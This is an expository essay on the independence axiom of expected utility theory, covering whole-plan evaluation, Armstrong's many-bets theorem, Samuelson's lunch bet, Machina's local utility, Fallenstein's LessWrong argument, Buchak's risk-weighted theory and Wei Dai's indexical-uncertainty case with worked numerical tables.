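An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse free information that it can ignore, because it can still do what it would have done without the information. Hill discusses Wakker's 1988 criticism, since repeated by others, that sophisticated agents that depart from expected utility sometimes refuse free information.

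In the running example, suppose the agent can either commit to one of the two plans now or wait until it learns whether E occurred and then choose. As in the upfront pump, a sophisticated agent foresees that it would take A after E, so it would pay up to 0.06 to commit now and avoid the information. The last row below is for an agent that also learns whether B would win, so it can take B if B would win and A otherwise.

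| What the agent learns before choosing | Sophisticated choice | Whole-plan evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Whether E occurs | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Whether E occurs and whether B would pay | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The sophisticated agent wants to know everything or nothing, and avoids learning only about E. Learning only about E would harm the agent because it would then act in a way that it now disapproves of. If it could commit to B first, learning about E would not harm it.

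Hill answers the charge by arguing that agreeing to hear a report changes what someone expects to learn, which can change their probabilities even before the report arrives. We should therefore value the report using the probabilities they would have after agreeing, just as someone buying insurance should use the chance of damage given that they have the policy. Hill concludes that a consistent agent refuses information only if accepting it means giving up other information.

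In one of Hill's cases, the investor already expects to learn whether performance is regular, and the company offers to tell her whether it is bad. She accepts if she will get both reports, but may refuse if the new report would replace the one she expects. Suppose it would, and she must choose between "regular" and "good". If she declines the offer, "regular" has a 1/3 chance of paying. If she accepts, she is so unsure what the report will say that her guaranteed chance falls to 2/15. Nobody would call it irrational to refuse a report that would replace a more useful one.

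The reply is weaker when she would otherwise hear nothing. Hill proves that she will welcome the report, whatever positions she has to choose from, if and only if every probability distribution she considers possible after agreeing to hear it is one she would also have considered possible after declining. All the distributions she would consider possible after declining give regular performance a 1/3 chance. After agreeing, her set of distributions must also be rectangular, so the chance that performance isn't bad and the chance that it is regular if it isn't bad must vary independently. Their product must still be 1/3, so neither can vary at all. To welcome the report whatever the positions, she would therefore have to settle on an exact chance of a bad result, and become an expected-utility maximiser, just by agreeing to listen. Otherwise she will refuse the report when choosing from some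 sets of positions, even though it replaces no other report.

Hill's reply also does not answer the charge against the sophisticated agent in the running example. That agent knows the probabilities and still refuses the news about E, even though the news replaces nothing.

Whole-plan evaluation does escape the charge. With the information, the agent can still do anything it could do without it, by planning to make the same choice whatever it learns. This plan gives the same final probabilities as making that choice without the information, so it has the same value. The best plan with the information therefore can't be worse than the best plan without it. In the running example, the agent plans to take B, hears that E has occurred and takes B. The news was worth nothing to the agent, but the agent had no reason to pay to avoid hearing it.

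The escape requires the agent to keep to its plan, and it also requires reduction. If the agent doubts that it would still take B after hearing about E, it has the same reason as the sophisticated agent to refuse. If it valued its plans in stages, it would value the plan to take B at 0.467 instead of 0.56 when it expected to hear about E. Its best plan would then be to take A, worth 0.50, so it would pay to avoid the news however firmly it could keep to a plan.

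## How close choosing by complete plans comes to expected utility

An agent that ranks complete plans considers all its choices together, so it may accept a hundred good bets as a package even if it would turn down one such bet on its own. If the package is large enough, the agent's caution hardly affects what it does, and it chooses almost as an expected-utility maximiser would, even though it has not adopted the independence axiom.

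### Armstrong's substitute for independence

Armstrong (2009) proved a result of this kind in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*. The post keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, and replaces independence with two conditions. Both take a utility scale as given and use it to measure a lottery's mean and standard deviation (how widely its outcomes spread around the mean).

- Standard deviation bound: for every ε above 0 there is a δ above 0 such that, for any positive mean μ, the agent prefers a lottery with mean μ and standard deviation below δμ to a guaranteed (1 − ε)μ.
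- No love of risk: the agent never prefers a lottery with a positive mean to getting that mean for certain.

Under the first condition, a lottery is worth almost its mean if its outcomes cluster closely enough around that mean. Suppose the agent can accept or refuse each of n independent lotteries, all with the same mean β > 0 and with standard deviations below some fixed K.

1. If the agent accepts them all, the total has a mean of nβ. The variances of independent lotteries add up, so the standard deviation of the total is below K√n.
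2. Relative to the mean, the standard deviation is therefore below K/(β√n), which shrinks as n grows. Once this is less than δ, the agent prefers accepting everything to a guaranteed (1 − ε)nβ.
3. Refusing more than a fraction ε of the lotteries leaves a total with a mean of at most (1 − ε)nβ. An agent that doesn't love risk finds this no better than the guaranteed sum, and so worse than accepting everything.

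With enough lotteries, then, the agent must accept as large a share of them as we like. A second version of the theorem allows the means to differ, as long as they all exceed some fixed β. The lotteries the agent accepts then account for almost all of the total mean of the lotteries offered.

The theorem takes the utility scale as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive theirs from all four axioms, and the three that remain without independence don't supply one. The choice of scale determines which lotteries count as narrow. In Armstrong's example, a 99.999% chance of £1 is close to a certainty if getting nothing has a utility of zero, and extremely risky if getting nothing has a utility of minus ten billion. Several readers raised the problem of choosing a scale, and one asked why an agent that violates independence should care about the average of any particular function. Armstrong added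 a note accepting that someone has to choose the scale in advance. The theorem therefore shows that the agent comes to maximise the expected total on a given scale, if its preferences satisfy the two conditions on that scale.

The agent in the running example satisfies both, provided the utilities of separate prizes add together. Given its weighting function, it never values a lottery above the lottery's mean or more than 0.41 standard deviations below it. It takes A when offered a single choice between A and B, but takes B in both when offered two independent choices of this kind at once, because it values two Bs at 2.08, two As at 2, and one of each at 1.93. An expected-utility maximiser with the same u would take B even in a single choice.

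### Adding lotteries and mixing them

Independence is about mixtures, in which the agent gets one lottery or the other, while Armstrong's theorem is about sums, in which it gets both. An earlier version of the argument used A + B to mean holding both lotteries, and some readers mistook this for a 50–50 mixture and couldn't make sense of the proof. The table shows the difference for an even bet to win 3 or lose 2.

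| What the agent holds | Possible results | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet | 3 or −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| An even chance of one bet or another like it | 3 or −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Two independent bets | 6, 1 or −4 | 1 | 3.54 |

Adding a second bet doubles the mean but increases the standard deviation by only 41%, while mixing the two bets leaves both quantities unchanged. So the theorem does not restore the independence axiom, and an agent that faces only the running example still has preferences that violate it. The theorem shows only that these preferences make little difference when an agent decides on many independent lotteries together.

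### A hundred bets

Suppose an agent must take all of a series of bets or none of it, and values the total payoff at its mean minus half its standard deviation.

| Number of bets | Mean | Standard deviation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.75 |
| 6 | 3 | 6.12 | −0.06 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 6.61 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 4,875 |

The value of n bets is 0.5n − 1.25√n, which is positive when n is at least seven. The average value per bet is 0.375 in a series of a hundred and 0.4875 in a series of ten thousand, close to the bet's mean of 0.5. Armstrong's proof gives a much weaker guarantee for this agent, because it ensures that the agent accepts over 90% of the bets only when there are more than 625.

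This rule is only an illustration, because it can violate dominance. It values a free ticket with a 10% chance of winning 10 at −0.5, so the agent would pay to get rid of a ticket that can't lose money. The rank-dependent agent of the running example doesn't violate dominance and behaves similarly. It refuses a series of up to three of these bets and accepts any longer one.

Both agents accept the series only because they judge it as a whole. An agent that applied the first rule to each bet separately would refuse all hundred. So would a sophisticated agent that could stop at any point. Past wins and losses change the mean of its total but not the standard deviation, so it would refuse the last bet whatever had happened before. Because it foresees this, it treats the second-last bet as the last and refuses that too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier bet. To collect the 37.5,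 the agent must be willing to take the hundredth bet as part of its plan, although it would refuse that bet in a fresh choice.

### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson used the same backward reasoning to reach the opposite recommendation. He had offered some lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused, saying the loss would hurt more than the gain would please. But the colleague offered to take a hundred such bets, thinking the law of averages would make a profit almost certain.

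Samuelson accepted that the chance of a profit was above 99%, but pointed out that the colleague could now lose $10,000. An expected-utility maximiser has to weigh that loss by its probability, however small. Samuelson proved that if such a person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could take them to, they must also refuse the series. Whatever the results of the earlier bets, they would do better to refuse the last one, so they would prefer the series without it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier bet in turn, so they would do better to take no bets at all.

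For example, suppose someone's utility from a total of x is −e^(−0.2x). At any level of wealth, this person refuses an even bet to win 3 or lose 2. They consider a hundred such bets equivalent to a sure loss of about 10, while the agent with the simple rule values the same series at 37.5. This person satisfies independence but never comes to choose by the average total.

This person's preferences break Armstrong's standard deviation bound when outcomes are measured in money. The bound requires the agent to tolerate a spread that grows in proportion to the mean, however large the sums, but this person's aversion to spread grows faster than that. The bound is therefore stricter than it looks, because an agent that satisfies it becomes nearly risk-neutral on the chosen scale, and an expected-utility maximiser need not be.

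Samuelson's theorem also requires that the single bet be refused at every wealth level the series could reach, which is a demanding condition. Samuelson warned in a closing footnote that a long series may be worth taking if the single bet becomes acceptable at higher levels of wealth. Consider an expected-utility maximiser who counts every unit of loss below their starting wealth twice. They refuse one bet, which has an expected utility of −0.5. Once they are 2 or more ahead, they would accept it, because it can't take them below where they started. A series of a hundred bets has an expected utility of about 49.8 for them. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite common. So we can't tell from the colleague's answer whether they violated independence.

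Samuelson suspected that the colleague was confusing adding risks with dividing them. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles the most it can lose. If it instead doubles the number of owners, each owner bears half as much of every loss. The colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. If the odds are good and the bets are small enough, any expected-utility maximiser will accept them, because utility is nearly proportional to money over a small enough range.

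### Where the convergence fails

Armstrong's theorem gives no guarantee if the risks are related. If one coin toss decides all hundred bets, the standard deviation is 250 instead of 25, and the series is worth −75 under the simple rule. Even a modest correlation can stop the convergence. If it is 0.16 or more between every pair of bets, the agent refuses the series however long it is.

A single large risk can also dominate the total, which is why the theorem requires a limit on the standard deviations. If the agent could add one even bet to win 3,000 or lose 2,000, an agent that maximised the expected total would take it along with the hundred small bets. Under the simple rule, the small bets alone are worth 37.5 and the whole package is worth about −700, so the agent takes the small bets and refuses the large one. Armstrong gave the example of insurance in the discussion of the post. Health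 insurance and household appliance insurance both cost more than they pay out on average, but an agent following this rule would probably insure only its health.

*On The Independence Axiom* objects that the theorem also excludes cases where wealth compounds. One bet it discusses multiplies a person's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, reaching 131 times the starting amount after a hundred rounds. But fifty heads and fifty tails would leave the person with about 0.5% of their starting wealth. The average is high only because of a few enormous fortunes. The standard deviation rises from 0.43 times the mean after one round to more than 4,000 times the mean after a hundred, so repetition makes this gamble riskier relative to its mean.

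The objection is right if the scale is money. But on a logarithmic scale the results of the rounds add together, because multiplying wealth adds to its logarithm. Heads adds 0.405 and tails subtracts 0.511, for an average of −0.053 a round. If the person bets only a quarter of their wealth each time, the average is +0.006. An agent that satisfies Armstrong's two conditions on this scale would therefore come to accept nearly all of these smaller bets. The theorem applies to compounding wealth once we choose a suitable scale, but that choice doesn't follow from the theorem.

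### Maximising the growth of wealth

Ergodicity economics offers a way to choose the scale. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, explains that its advocates look for a transformation of wealth whose average growth over a long time equals its average growth across the possible outcomes. This is why the growth-maximising investor uses a logarithmic scale when gains and losses multiply wealth and a linear one when they add to or subtract from it. In an experiment by Meder and colleagues, people's choices fitted a roughly logarithmic utility function in the first case and a linear one in the second. Critics replied that the researchers should have compared the theory with a multi-period version of expected utility.

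This investor satisfies independence when it faces only compounding bets, although Kendiukhov argues that it violates the axiom. The investor maximises expected logarithmic utility over such bets. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two compounding bets the investor will hold for ever. If the investor values this lottery at the average of the two growth rates, the lottery's value is linear in probability, as independence requires.

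Kendiukhov's argument therefore depends on the change of scale. If gambles A and B share a component C that compounds, the investor compares them by the logarithm of wealth and may prefer A. If C adds to wealth instead, the investor compares them by the amount of money and may prefer B. The difficulty is that the investor can accept or refuse the same bet depending on how it is described. Suppose an investor with $100 has an even chance of ending with $150 or $60. If the bet is described as adding $50 or subtracting $40, the investor accepts it because the average gain is $5. If it is described as multiplying wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, the investor refuses it because it lowers the average logarithm of wealth.

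The probabilities of final wealth are the same under both descriptions, so this investor has no single ranking of lotteries over final wealth for independence to apply to. If the outcomes include the process that produced the money, the two bets are different lotteries, and treating them differently doesn't violate the axiom.

It is also unclear how the investor would compare the two kinds of bet. One commenter argued that the theory can't rank some pairs of bets, because no single transformation suits both. Kendiukhov answered that the investor can apply a different transformation to each. But this gives a percentage for one bet and a sum of money for the other, so the investor still needs a rule to compare them.

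Lawson's axioms for growth maximisation include one called independence, but it concerns dividing wealth between assets, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom concerns dividing probability between lotteries. Under Lawson's axiom, someone who prefers asset A to asset B must also prefer a portfolio of A and C to the same portfolio with B in place of A. An investor with logarithmic utility can break this rule while satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom. For a single round of the bet above, such an investor prefers holding only cash to staking everything, but prefers staking a quarter and keeping the rest in cash to holding only cash.

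Kendiukhov also defends growth maximisation on the grounds that, after enough rounds, it almost certainly leaves an investor richer than maximising expected wealth would. Samuelson's 1963 paper shows why probably ending up richer can't serve as a general test of which option is better. Let X be a 51% chance of gaining 1 and a 49% chance of losing 10, let Y be no change, and let Z be a 51% chance of losing 1 and a 49% chance of gaining 10. X probably beats Y, and Y probably beats Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X about 74% of the time, which completes a cycle. Ranking bets by their growth rates avoids such cycles, but it then needs a different justification. Another limitation, which Lawson acknowledges, is that the theory concerns growth over an unlimited time, while people's lives are finite.

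### Local utility functions

Armstrong's argument needs many lotteries. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, found a connection with expected utility that holds even for a single decision, provided that the agent's preferences are smooth. A smooth curve looks straight under enough magnification. Likewise, if an agent's value V changes smoothly with the probabilities, its preferences among lotteries close to a given lottery F look like those of an expected-utility maximiser. As *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) restates the result, for any lottery G near F,

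V(G) − V(F) = ∫U(x; F)[dG(x) − dF(x)] + a remainder,

where the remainder shrinks faster than the distance between the two lotteries. The integral is the difference between their expected utilities under U(x; F), the local utility function at F.

Suppose F is the lottery from the agent's best plan, and that the agent can randomise between plans, which makes the set of available lotteries convex. Because F maximises V, a small step from F towards any other available lottery G can't increase V. G therefore can't have a higher expected local utility than F, so the best plan also maximises the expectation of some utility function.

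That function may change from one problem to the next. For the three prizes in the running example, we can calculate it from the slope of the weighting function. The table sets the utility of $1M to 1.

| Problem | $0 | $1M | $3M | Expected utility of the A option | Expected utility of the B option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh choice, where the agent takes A | 0 | 1 | 1.45 | 1 | 0.725 |
| Choice of a plan before E, where it plans to take B | 0 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.667 | 0.933 |

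Someone who saw only one of these decisions could describe it as maximising expected utility. But the utilities from the first row would value the plan to take A at 0.667 and the plan to take B at 0.483, so they would predict the wrong plan. Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, makes the general point that a local utility function approximates small changes but does not stay the same when the risk changes a lot.

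The condition about randomising matters too. The mother with one treat would like to toss a coin to decide which child gets it. If she has no coin and gives the treat to her daughter, her local utility at that point is higher for giving it to her son, because she would welcome even a small chance of his getting it. Her best available choice therefore doesn't maximise expected local utility. With a coin, her best plan is a fair toss, and at that plan her local utilities for the two children are equal. An expected-utility maximiser with those utilities would be just as happy to pick a child outright as to toss the coin, whereas the mother prefers to toss it.

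Expected utility theory requires one utility function to explain all of an agent's choices, so finding a separate function for each problem is a much weaker result. It still lets people who reject independence use some of the theory's methods. If every local utility function rises with money, for example, the agent never prefers a stochastically dominated lottery.

### After an improbable event

Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, studied agents that take past risks into account when choosing, as Machina proposed. They proved that if such an agent has smooth preferences, those preferences come arbitrarily close to expected utility after a sufficiently improbable event.

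The agent ranks the original lottery as a whole. If it had only a small chance of reaching the present choice, its options there change only a small part of that lottery. The resulting lotteries are all close to one another, so the local approximation is accurate. The table shows this for the choice between A and B when the agent would have got nothing if it hadn't reached that choice.

| Chance of reaching the choice | Value of planning A | Value of planning B | B's value divided by A's |
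|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.933 | 0.93 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| 1/4 | 0.143 | 0.187 | 1.31 |
| 1/100 | 0.00503 | 0.00702 | 1.40 |

For an expected-utility maximiser with the same u, every entry in the last column would be 1.40. Almost everyone's present situation depends on many events that were once unlikely. An agent with smooth preferences that evaluates complete plans from an early enough point in time should therefore make most of its choices almost as expected utility theory describes.

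The agent would still violate independence, because its utility function depends on what would otherwise have happened. If it would otherwise have got $1M instead of nothing, its preferences after an improbable event would again be close to expected utility, but $3M would be worth only 1.45 times as much as $1M, so it would take A.

Segal (1997), in *Dynamic consistency and reference points*, showed that an agent with a preference ranking at each node of a decision tree can satisfy both reduction and dynamic consistency without its preferences approaching expected utility. One of the agent's later indifference curves must be straight, but the others can take any shape.

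Chambers and Echenique (2025) instead consider the size of the violation. They prove that if an agent almost satisfies the axioms of expected utility, some utility function that represents its choices is close to one of the expected-utility form, and they calculate how close. The result applies to an agent that violates independence only slightly, whether or not it plans ahead. An agent with larger violations must face many independent risks, or take enough of the past into account, before its choices come close to those of an expected-utility maximiser.

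## Arguments for independence that do not rest on exploitation

An agent that carries out its best complete plan avoids money pumps whether or not its preferences satisfy independence. To show that it should satisfy the axiom anyway, a defender of expected utility has to find fault with how the agent ranks plans, even though no trader can profit from that ranking. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati 2016) reports that arguments of this kind helped persuade Paul Samuelson, at first a severe critic, to accept expected utility theory.

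### Samuelson's argument from mutually exclusive prizes

Preferences among ordinary goods often violate a condition like independence. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the matching right shoe (the shoes are complements), and an apple may be worth less to someone who already has plenty of pears (the fruits are substitutes). *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017) recounts that Samuelson long regarded expected utility as just a simple approximation, like the assumption that goods are separable.

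Samuelson came to accept the axiom in 1950. Samuelson's *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952) credits "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'". The argument has four steps:

1. What one good is worth to a person can depend on another good only if the person has both.
2. The prizes in a lottery are mutually exclusive, so the person only ever gets one of them.
3. So what a prize is worth does not depend on the lottery's other prizes.
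4. So replacing one prize with a better one improves the lottery, whatever the other prizes are.

HET Website's *The Early Debates* illustrates this with two travel agencies. One offers a chance of a ticket to Paris and the other the same chance of a ticket to London. Customers who don't get a ticket get vouchers for London theatres. The vouchers would go well with a ticket to London, but nobody gets both, so they give someone who prefers Paris no reason to switch agencies.

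Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, find the same idea in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, which never states independence as an axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern apply the mixing operation to whole classes of equally good lotteries, which makes sense only if swapping a lottery for an equally good one never changes the value of a mixture. That is a version of independence. They compared the operation to adding masses, where experiments had long established that replacing an object with another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker point out that independence has no such support.

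The agent in the running example accepts the first three steps when the prizes are final outcomes. It gives $1M a utility of 1 in every lottery. It also accepts step 4 for final outcomes, because the step then amounts to stochastic dominance. It rejects step 4 only when the prize is itself a lottery, such as B. Someone who receives B ends up with $3M or nothing, and B's chance of nothing adds to any chance of nothing elsewhere in the larger lottery.

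For this agent, chances of prizes can therefore act like complements. It plans to take B if C is nothing but A if C is $1M, because a million in one branch and a million in the other add up to a guarantee, much as two shoes make a pair. A defender of Samuelson can point out that the guarantee is gone once the draw takes place, and that only one prize remains to enjoy. But the agent has to rank the lotteries before the draw, and knowing that it will get only one prize doesn't settle how to combine several possible prizes into one ranking.

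### Savage's dominance principle

Samuelson also corresponded at length with Leonard Savage, and accounts differ about which of Savage's arguments persuaded him. Fishburn and Wakker report that Savage first convinced Samuelson with an argument about making book against people, and that Samuelson later found the point about exclusive prizes more convincing. *Samuelson & Expected Utility*, drawing on Moscati, credits a single sentence from a 1950 letter, in which Savage wrote that any sane person would prefer one action to another if its consequence is never worse and is better in some possible event.

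This sounds undeniable, but it depends on what counts as a consequence. In the running example, three equally likely events determine the final prize.

| Plan | E occurs and B would win | E occurs and B would lose | E does not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Take B | $3M | $0 | $0 |

If consequences are final prizes, neither plan dominates the other, and Savage's sentence allows the agent to prefer either. If B itself counts as the consequence of the second plan when E occurs, the agent prefers A in that event and is indifferent if E does not occur, so the sentence requires the agent to plan to take A. Only the second reading supports independence, and it assumes that the agent may compare A with B without considering the rest of the lottery.

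In Savage's best-known illustration, which Fishburn and Wakker retell, a businessman would buy a property if the Republican candidate won the next election and also if the Democrat won. It seems obvious that he should buy it without waiting for the result, partly because we picture him valuing the property the same way before and after the election. An agent that cares about its overall spread of risks need not value it the same way at both times.

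Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) show in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage's separability postulate is equivalent to a dominance condition that is stronger than a more basic dominance axiom. Someone can therefore accept the basic axiom and still ask for a reason to accept the stronger condition.

### Fallenstein's argument from evidence

In the LessWrong post *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Fallenstein (2012) tried to give a reason to accept independence that does not rest on exploitation. The post begins with a doubt that whole-plan evaluation raises, which is that an agent might violate the axiom only where nobody can take advantage of it. Fallenstein answers by asking what it takes to steer the future in a consistent direction.

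In the post, you write a formula that tells a "genie", an AI that reasons perfectly about probabilities, how to choose among giant lookup tables. Each table is a complete plan for every situation the genie might meet. Fallenstein then asks you to accept these premises:

- The formula ranks all the options from best to worst, and the genie takes the best one available.
- An outcome records everything about the world that matters to your final goals, so you are indifferent between actions that are certain to produce the same outcome.
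- You are also indifferent between actions that give the same probabilities of outcomes, which is a form of reduction.
- Your preferences respond to news in the way that the probabilities of hypotheses do.

(Fallenstein does not consider continuity a requirement of rationality. Without it, an agent that satisfies independence still maximises expected utility as far as its most important concern goes.)

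The last premise is supposed to yield independence. It relies on a rule called conservation of expected evidence. For a hypothesis H and an event E,

P(H) = P(E)P(H | E) + P(not E)P(H | not E).

The present probability of a hypothesis is a weighted average of the probabilities it might have after a test. If the test has two possible results and one would raise the probability, the other must lower it. Fallenstein applies the same reasoning to actions. If one result would make an action more attractive than it seems now, and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find the action more attractive than you do.

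Suppose a being called Omega invites you to bet on a coin. A correct bet on heads pays $10,000, a correct bet on tails pays $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3% chance that Omega has left and will cancel the game. If the game goes ahead, you would rather have bet on heads, and if it doesn't, your bet makes no difference, so you should bet on heads.

Taken literally, this rule about attractive actions is weaker than independence, although Fallenstein calls the two equivalent. The rule restricts how news can change the value of one action, while independence restricts how two actions compare.

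| Plan | Value before the news | Value after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Take A if E occurs | 0.50 | 1 or 0 |
| Take B if E occurs | 0.56 | 0.933 or 0 |
| Toss a coin to get A or B | 0.857 | 1 or 0.933 |

The first two plans obey the rule, since E is good news for both and its absence is bad news for both. The coin toss breaks it, because either result would make the agent value its position more highly. This is a real oddity in the agent's preferences, but an agent can avoid it and still violate independence. The weighted-utility agent from an earlier section does so. It assigns the same values to the first two plans but values the coin toss at 0.96, so it passes the test in all three rows. The literal rule, together with its mirror image for bad news, amounts to betweenness.

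To derive independence, we have to apply the rule to the advantage of one plan over another. A has an advantage of 0.067 over B if E occurs, and the plans are equal if it does not. The weighted average is an advantage of about 0.044 for A, yet the agent initially values B 0.06 more than A. A mismatch like this between probabilities would violate the probability calculus, but an agent's values don't have to follow a similar rule unless we have already assumed that they are linear in probability, or at least that what the plans share cannot affect their ranking, which is the independence axiom itself.

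The key step assumes what it should prove. It may still persuade someone who hadn't noticed how closely independence resembles a rule they already follow for beliefs. But a person can consistently follow that rule for beliefs and evaluate lotteries with a rank-dependent formula.

Fallenstein's set-up makes the assumption harder to justify, because the genie chooses once among complete tables and then follows the chosen table. It never has to decide what it would prefer after hearing the news. *On The Independence Axiom* criticises the post for placing the genie outside time, but grants that independence is almost trivially true within that set-up. This concedes too much, because a genie using a rank-dependent formula could find the highest-valued table just as easily as one using an expected-utility formula.

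Fallenstein also argues that you can't steer the world towards a probability distribution, because a distribution is not a feature of the world. Someone who wants to save lives, for instance, should doubt that the better plan at 12:01 depends on what they could have decided at 11:59. This argument works against an agent that wants a certain distribution for its own sake, but the rank-dependent agent may want only money. Since it can't choose its outcome directly, it has to rank distributions somehow, as an expected-utility maximiser does.

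Fallenstein handles fairness in the familiar way, by including the fair toss in the description of the outcome. Fallenstein also imagines a parent who wants to toss a coin to decide which child gets a car, but who could instead ask the children's eccentric old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better. If the parent thinks the teacher is equally likely to name either child but still prefers the coin, the parent cares about more than probabilities. Such a parent rejects reduction even before considering independence, so the case is a poor guide to preferences that concern only probabilities.

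*On The Independence Axiom* describes another defence, which a LessWrong contributor called Academian proposed in 2010. Under this proposal, an agent counts as indifferent between two options unless it would give up some probability of the outcomes that matter to get the one it prefers. A parent can then slightly prefer the coin toss without violating the axiom. The proposal doesn't help with the running example, where the agent would accept a lower chance of $3M to keep the plan it prefers.

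### Buchak and the shape of a lottery

Lara Buchak denies that an agent has to value a gamble at the average of its possible results. In her theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, what someone should prefer depends on utilities, probabilities and how much weight they decide to give to what happens in worse cases compared with better ones. A risk function r represents that decision and replaces w in the rank-dependent formula. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the value of each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the chance of getting it. With the running example's numbers, an equal chance of $0, $1M and $3M is worth 0 + ½ × 1 + ⅕ × 1.8 = 0.86. Allais had instead proposed adjusting a gamble's expected utility for how widely and how unevenly its results spread. That makes riskiness a separate good or bad feature of the gamble, whereas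 in Buchak's theory the agent's attitude to risk lies in how it combines the possible results.

The encyclopedia compares choosing r to a problem of distributive justice among one's possible future selves. Suppose one policy would give two people $1M each, and another would give one of them $3M and the other nothing. Someone who cares about equality may choose the first. Now add a third person who gets nothing under either policy. Both policies are now unequal, so the person choosing may prefer the one with the larger total. If the recipients are equally probable possible selves, these are the preferences in the running example.

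The theory can also explain ordinary caution about small bets without implying extreme caution about large ones. The encyclopedia cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which shows that expected-utility maximisers cannot always combine the two. If they would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. An agent with the running example's weighting function and utility proportional to money refuses the small bet but accepts the large one once the possible gain exceeds $2,000.

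The comparison with people has limits, however. When a policy makes one person rich and another poor, both exist and the poor one has to live with the result, whereas only one possible self will ever exist. Samuelson's point about exclusive prizes applies again, with more force, because no actual person suffers from inequality among possible selves. Buchak's defenders can answer that the decision-maker doesn't know which self they will turn out to be, and that rationality leaves them free to care more about the bad possibilities. But then the freedom to weigh risks supports the theory, and the comparison with equality only illustrates it.

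Concern for the worse off doesn't always conflict with independence. Someone might hold that a benefit matters more the poorer its recipient is, however well others are doing. They can judge each person's position separately, so adding an unaffected third person never changes their ranking of policies. An expected-utility maximiser with diminishing marginal utility treats the possible outcomes of a gamble in the same way. The analogy between people and outcomes supports Buchak only if it involves caring how people stand relative to each other, and so how an outcome stands relative to outcomes that will not happen.

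One objection the encyclopedia lists to theories like Buchak's is that the agent will evaluate consequences inconsistently. In the running example, the agent gives a half chance of $1M twice as much weight when the other half of the lottery pays $3M as when it pays nothing. Critics find it hard to see why the same chance of the same prize should count for more in one lottery than in the other. The agent can reply that $1M is the worst outcome in the first lottery and the best in the second, though its utility is 1 in both. The two sides disagree about whether this reply gives a reason for the difference or merely restates the formula.

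A commenter on Fallenstein's post argued against averaging by comparing a gamble to a distribution of utility among people. In a population of a billion, giving one person a billion and one units of utility and everyone else nothing produces a higher average than giving each person one unit. The commenter asked why, if that distribution seems wrong, anyone should take a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion and one units over one unit for certain. Another commenter replied that an outcome having that much utility means that it is worth the gamble. This is correct for von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which the theorem derives from preferences that already satisfy independence. But it doesn't answer someone like Buchak, who takes utility to measure how much the agent values an outcome, without settling which gambles to take.

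### Caring about possibilities that did not occur

Samuelson's argument assumes that only one branch of a lottery occurs. In *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, LessWrong contributor Wei Dai (2009) described a case where that assumption fails, in which you are uncertain about where or when you are in the world, rather than about what the world is like.

In Dai's game, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms, each with three buttons. You want at least one of you to receive an effective vaccine. Exactly one of two vaccines works, and you have no idea which. Since you and your copy are in the same position, you can both expect to press the same button.

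| Button | The original gets | The copy gets | Chance that at least one of you is immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vaccine A | Vaccine A | 1/2 |
| B | Vaccine B | Vaccine B | 1/2 |
| C | Vaccine A | Vaccine B | 1 |

From your perspective, button C gives you a half chance of vaccine A and a half chance of vaccine B. You are indifferent between the vaccines but strictly prefer the mixture, which violates independence. The vaccines are complements here because one of you gets A and the other gets B.

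Dai considers describing the consequences for both of you instead. Button C then has a single certain result, in which each of you gets a different vaccine, and independence is not violated. But the probability of being the original no longer affects the decision. The example therefore shows that we can't treat places in one world as alternative worlds. It does not justify the agent in the running example in violating independence, since E cannot both occur and fail to occur.

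In the comments, Vladimir Nesov argued that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two agents will exist. Each could produce 10 units of what it wants or 15 units of what the other wants. Before the toss, each can expect 5 units if both serve themselves, or 7.5 if both serve each other. The trade works only if each agent can figure out what the other would have done.

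In a related puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. One commenter argued that after tails you should keep your money, because paying can no longer win you anything. An agent that chose its policy before the toss would choose to pay, since that policy gains $4,950 on average and refusing gains nothing.

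Dai's later updateless decision theory reflects this second view. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, as if it had not yet observed anything. It then follows the policy without discarding the possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Dai explains in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom* that the exchange with Nesov informed the theory, which followed two months later. A resolute agent gets a similar result by keeping to a plan it made earlier, but an updateless agent does not need to have made one.

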